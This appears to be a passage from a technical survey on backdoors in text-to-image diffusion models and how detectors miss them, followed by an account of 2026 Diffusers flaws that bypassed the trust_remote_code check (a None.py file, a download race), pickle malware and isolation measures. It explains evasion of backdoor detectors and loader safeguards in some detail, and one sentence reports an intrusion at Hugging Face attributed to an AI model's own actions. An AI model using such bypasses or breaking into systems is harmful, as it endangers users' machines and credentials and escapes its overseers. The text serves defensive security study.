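| None | 11.4 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.7 | 68.5 | 99.0 | 85.8 |
| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 83.7 | 69.9 | 68.6 | 67.5 |
| IBA (text encoder) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 83.0 | 25.7 |
| Personalization (a few pictures) | 36.4 | 27.9 | 100 | 28.5 |
| BadT2I (doctored data) | 13.6 | 7.4 | 96.0 | 46.5 |
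| EvilEdit (cross-attention) | 35.2 | 10.8 | 22.2 | 37.0 |
| SemBD (cross-attention) | 25.8 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
| SemBD, target with one object | 100 | 98.0 | 34.0 | 15.7 |

NaviT2I caught most of the word-based backdoors but did badly against direct edits to cross-attention. Against the full version of SemBD, three of the four detectors flagged about as many prompts as they did on a clean model, or fewer.

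The last row helps explain why. When the target was a single object, T2IShield caught nearly every triggered prompt. SemBD normally uses a target with several objects, which spreads the attention and hides the assimilation. *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which introduced IBA, instead trained the text encoder to make the attention maps less alike.

Assimilation also doesn't occur with every backdoor. Chew et al. (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found none in backdoors made by Textual Inversion, which teaches the model a new word from a few pictures. They propose rewording prompts before they reach the model, so that "beautiful car" becomes "beautiful automobile" and no longer matches the trigger. This worked against all the attacks they tested, but SemBD was designed to withstand such rewording.

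The detection rates make some detectors look better than they are. Single-prompt T2IShield's detection rate on the Rickrolling model is 83.7 percent in the table, but in a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts its accuracy was only 47 percent, which is worse than chance. It must have flagged most of the clean prompts. NaviT2I's accuracy on IBA was 49.5 percent. The two sets of results can't come from identical runs, because NaviT2I's reported accuracy on Rickrolling (88.3 percent) is higher than its detection rate would allow. All these figures come from SemBD's designers, who had an interest in showing that existing detectors fail.

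Each defence also leaves part of the pipeline unchecked:

| Defence | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping values during denoising | The latent or image as it forms | Triggers in the prompt |
| T2IShield | Attention maps | Targets with several objects, and models without separate cross-attention |
| NaviT2I | The effect of each word | Triggers spread over a sentence or outside the prompt |
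| UFID | Variety among the images | Backdoors that still allow varied images |
| Rewording | The exact text of the prompt | Triggers based on meaning, noise, edge maps or other adapters |
| Semantic probing | Distances between related phrases | Unexpected trigger phrases, and pairs of LoRAs |

Clipping is the simplest of these defenses, and Chou and colleagues considered it promising against BadDiffusion. They found that the results of pruning suspicious neurons depended heavily on the settings used. To check LoRAs, Lyu and colleagues propose semantic probing, in which an inspector measures the similarity between phrases such as "car" and "cool car" with and without the LoRA. A sudden drop suggests a backdoor. The inspector has to guess which phrases to try, so the method works better for common words than for rare ones.

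None of these methods checks the training data. A detector that looks for unusual prompts would also struggle with Silent Branding, because the logo can appear with any prompt.

For pairs of LoRAs, a measure that *LoRango* uses to analyse its own attack could double as a test. With the same prompt and seed, the user generates four images and compares their features y:

I = y(both) − y(Signature only) − y(Payload only) + y(neither)

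If the two files' effects add up, I is zero. Harmless LoRAs can interact too, so an inspector would first have to measure how large I usually is for ordinary pairs. A user with two LoRAs could run this check with four generations per prompt. Five LoRAs form ten pairs, so the check would need 16 generations per prompt: one with no LoRA, five with one each and ten with two.

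## Code execution through the pipeline loader

A repository that exploits a flaw in the loading software can run its author's code on the user's computer, with access to the user's files and passwords, whereas a malicious LoRA can only change the images the model generates. In 2026 researchers disclosed three such flaws in Diffusers, the Hugging Face library that many people use to run Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

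### How Diffusers assembles a pipeline

A user normally loads a pipeline by giving the function `from_pretrained` the name of a repository. The Diffusers library then downloads an index file, `model_index.json`, which names a class (a piece of program code) for the pipeline and one for each component. Each component has its own folder of weights and settings. Diffusers already contains the code for common pipelines, so it usually needs to download only the index, settings and weights.

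Some repositories also need their own code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) explains that a settings file often can't describe a new architecture, so developers have to publish Python code with the weights. The study analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms, covering many kinds of model besides image generators. In Diffusers, custom code can define the whole pipeline or a single component, such as an unusual U-Net.

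This code runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. The setting `trust_remote_code`, which is False by default, should keep it from running without permission. When it is False, the library should stop with an error message that includes the file's name and a suggestion to read the file first.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), by the researchers at the security company Zafran who found the flaws, describes the two stages of loading before version 0.38.0. In the first stage, a function called `download` fetched the index, looked for custom code, applied the setting and fetched the remaining files. In the second, `from_pretrained` read the index again from the disk, worked out which files it needed and ran any custom code among them. Only the first stage applied the setting, so any custom code that it missed and the second stage found would run without permission.

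### Five ways past the check

The three flaws have entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and cover five ways past the check:

| Flaw and severity (out of 10) | What the check examined | What the loader ran |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44513 (8.8), code from a second repository | The first repository's list of files | Code from the second repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, local pipeline with code from a repository | Nothing | Code from the repository |
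| CVE-2026-44513, local pipeline with a custom component | Nothing | The component's code |
| CVE-2026-44827 (8.8) | Whether the user or the index had named custom code | A file whose name matched Python's word for a missing value |
| CVE-2026-45804 (7.5) | An earlier version of the index | Code named in a later version |

Diffusers lets a user load weights from one repository and pipeline code from another. The OSV vulnerability database entry *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) reports that in this case, the `trust_remote_code` check looked for the code file in the wrong repository, found nothing, and let the load continue. In the other two variants of CVE-2026-44513, the pipeline was already on the user's disk, so the library didn't call `download`, the function that contained the check. Saving a pipeline first and loading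 it later was therefore no safer unless the user also inspected the files.

CVE-2026-44827 required nothing unusual from the user. When a user didn't name a custom pipeline, the variable for its name held `None`, Python's null value. The first stage correctly took this to mean there was no custom code, but the second stage inserted the value into a file name and looked for `None.py`. If an attacker had put a file with that name in the repository, the library ran it, even though the index listed only a standard pipeline. The user still received a working pipeline, so nothing seemed wrong.

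CVE-2026-45804 is a race condition, a fault that depends on timing. The first stage made two requests to Hugging Face, one for the index and one for everything else, and each read from the newest version of the repository. An attacker who changed the repository between the requests could pass the check with a clean index and then give the loader one that named custom code. The gap lasted about 0.5 seconds according to OSV's *Diffusers* (2026), the advisory for this flaw, and about 0.3 seconds according to Zaban and Shani.

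According to both accounts, an attacker couldn't reliably catch any particular download but could catch some by repeatedly changing a popular repository. If a repository had 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, one would start every 8.6 seconds. With a gap of 0.5 seconds, each change would catch 0.06 downloads on average, so an attacker would need about 17 changes to catch one. The attacker would also have to undo each change quickly, because users who started loading just after it would get the usual error about custom code. The race has a lower severity score than the other two flaws because its attack complexity is rated high and theirs is rated low; the published ratings are otherwise identical.

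The two separate requests explain only the race, although Zaban and Shani trace every variant to them. Loading a pipeline from a local folder skips both requests, and `None.py` could have been in the repository all along. OSV's more general explanation for CVE-2026-44513 is that the check was in the download function instead of at the point where the library loads code. GCVE's advisory for CVE-2026-44827 (2026) treats the `None.py` mistake as a separate defect, although it notes that the same repair fixes both. If Hugging Face had only made the two requests return the same version, the race would have stopped but the other four routes would have stayed open.

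### The repair in version 0.38.0

Zaban and Shani reported the `None.py` flaw and the race on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on 30 April. The new version moves the check into `get_cached_module_file`, a function that handles every Python file the library loads from a folder, a repository or a mirror. The check now applies to the file about to run, regardless of how the loader determined its name. It should therefore also block attacks that use a newly discovered way of naming a file, provided the file still passes through that function.

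The advisory lists three workarounds for people who can't upgrade, which OSV calls "mitigations, not fixes". One is to load only from trusted sources after an audit. But Siddiq and colleagues point out that an attacker may hijack a trusted account, and the race could make an audit out of date in half a second. Another is to read the pipeline code before loading it from a second repository, which helps only against the two variants that involve such code.

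The remaining workaround is to search a local copy for unexpected Python files, such as `None.py` or a custom U-Net, before loading it. However, when a user passes a repository name to `from_pretrained`, the function downloads and loads the files in one step, with no chance to inspect them in between.

Upgrading the library also doesn't update the copies inside other software. By 28 August, Red Hat had fixed one version of OpenShift AI but still listed components of several other products as affected, according to MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-44513.

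Transformers, the Hugging Face library that usually supplies the text encoders for diffusion pipelines, has had similar problems. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes a flaw that let a model's settings file run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code` set to False. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2 when the `kernels` package was also installed, and version 5.3.0 fixed it.

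CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports a less serious flaw in the order of operations. Some versions of Transformers saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before checking for permission, though the library did block the file from running.

The repair doesn't protect users who set `trust_remote_code` to True because their model needs custom code. Zaban and Shani found another race condition in Transformers that affects these users. After a user reads and approves a repository's code, the library may fetch a newer version, which it runs after printing only a warning. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

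### Has anyone exploited the flaws?

There is no public evidence of attacks using the three Diffusers flaws. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, classifies vulnerabilities by whether anyone has exploited them. On 14 May 2026, it labelled CVE-2026-44513 "none". MITRE's record for CVE-2026-44827 shows that CISA labelled that flaw "poc" the same day, meaning a demonstration was public. CISA also labelled the race condition "poc" on 15 July. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) covered all three flaws in August and mentioned no attacks.

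CISA made each of these entries on the day the record appeared, so they wouldn't reflect later attacks. Victims might also not have noticed an attack, since the pipeline worked normally. GCVE's *Diffusers* (2026) gives a more recent figure for the race, an EPSS score of 0.0037 on 15 October. This is a statistical forecast of about a 0.4 percent chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days.

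The severity scores measure how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not how likely one is. Download counts don't establish that either. The figure of about 7 million Diffusers downloads a month, which Zaban and Shani argue makes exploitation more likely, includes repeated installs by automated systems, and many users never load a stranger's repository.

Attackers have succeeded without exploiting a software flaw. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a campaign that began in September 2026. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, most of them posing as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The attack relied on users setting `trust_remote_code` to True. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency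 miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, though Pluto Security cautions that this isn't the number of infected machines. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Hugging Face's automated scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, so they missed the harmful code, which was ordinary Python. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days.

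### Pickle and safetensors

A weight file can also run code by itself if it uses pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file, and they can call functions chosen by whoever made it. The `trust_remote_code` setting applies to separate Python files, so Siddiq and colleagues treat pickle as a distinct problem.

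Attackers have used pickle in practice. The security company Rapid7 found model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access tools. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a file that people downloaded 108 times in three days. None of the platform's scanners had flagged it, though some hadn't yet run. A check of the file's size would have exposed it, because 10.2 kilobytes can hold only about 5,000 weights at two bytes each, and even small language models have millions.

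The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data. The file starts with a list of each array's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves, so the loader never has to follow instructions from the file. Jolera's *When Trusted Platforms Carry Malware* recommends it over pickle for this reason. But safetensors would not have stopped any of the attacks on Diffusers, because the malicious code was in a separate Python file, such as `None.py`, which a repository can contain even if all its weights are stored in safetensors.

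### Pinned revisions, signing and isolation

Hugging Face identifies each version of a repository by a commit hash, and a user can pin a revision by requesting a specific hash instead of the newest version. Pinning closes the race in Diffusers because both requests then return the same files. It also protects users if an attacker later hijacks the account and uploads something harmful. It does not help if the pinned version is itself malicious, so the user still has to inspect that version. Any vulnerable release would have run `None.py` from a pinned repository that contained it.

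A digital signature lets the user confirm that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these files. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who alters files during the download or in the user's local cache. A signature would expose the change if the software verified it at every load. It would help against a hijacked account only if the hijacker hadn't also obtained the key. Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and publishes the result as an improved version. The attacker could sign that version with their own valid key, so users would also need to know whose key to expect.

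Isolation limits the damage once malicious code is running. An operator can load unfamiliar models in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords and can reach only a few network addresses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Jeremy Powell, security chief at Sumo Logic, recommends restricting outgoing connections, dividing up the network and managing credentials carefully. Restricting the network would probably have stopped the cryptocurrency miner from earning anything. A container alone would not have, because it needs access to the graphics card to run the model, and the miner could have used the card too.

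Malware can also escape a container. Antipov reports that a later version of the Qwen2 malware included a script that could break out of its container and take over the host. In July 2026, an intrusion at Hugging Face started with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. Zaban and Shani report that the intruder gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models. The intrusion shows how much an attacker can reach from one poorly isolated machine, although it didn't involve the Diffusers flaws.

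These measures don't protect against a backdoor in the weights. A tampered text encoder can come in a safetensors file with a valid signature and the expected hash. It contains no code, so setting `trust_remote_code=False` doesn't block it, and the images the pipeline generates with it leave the container as normal output.
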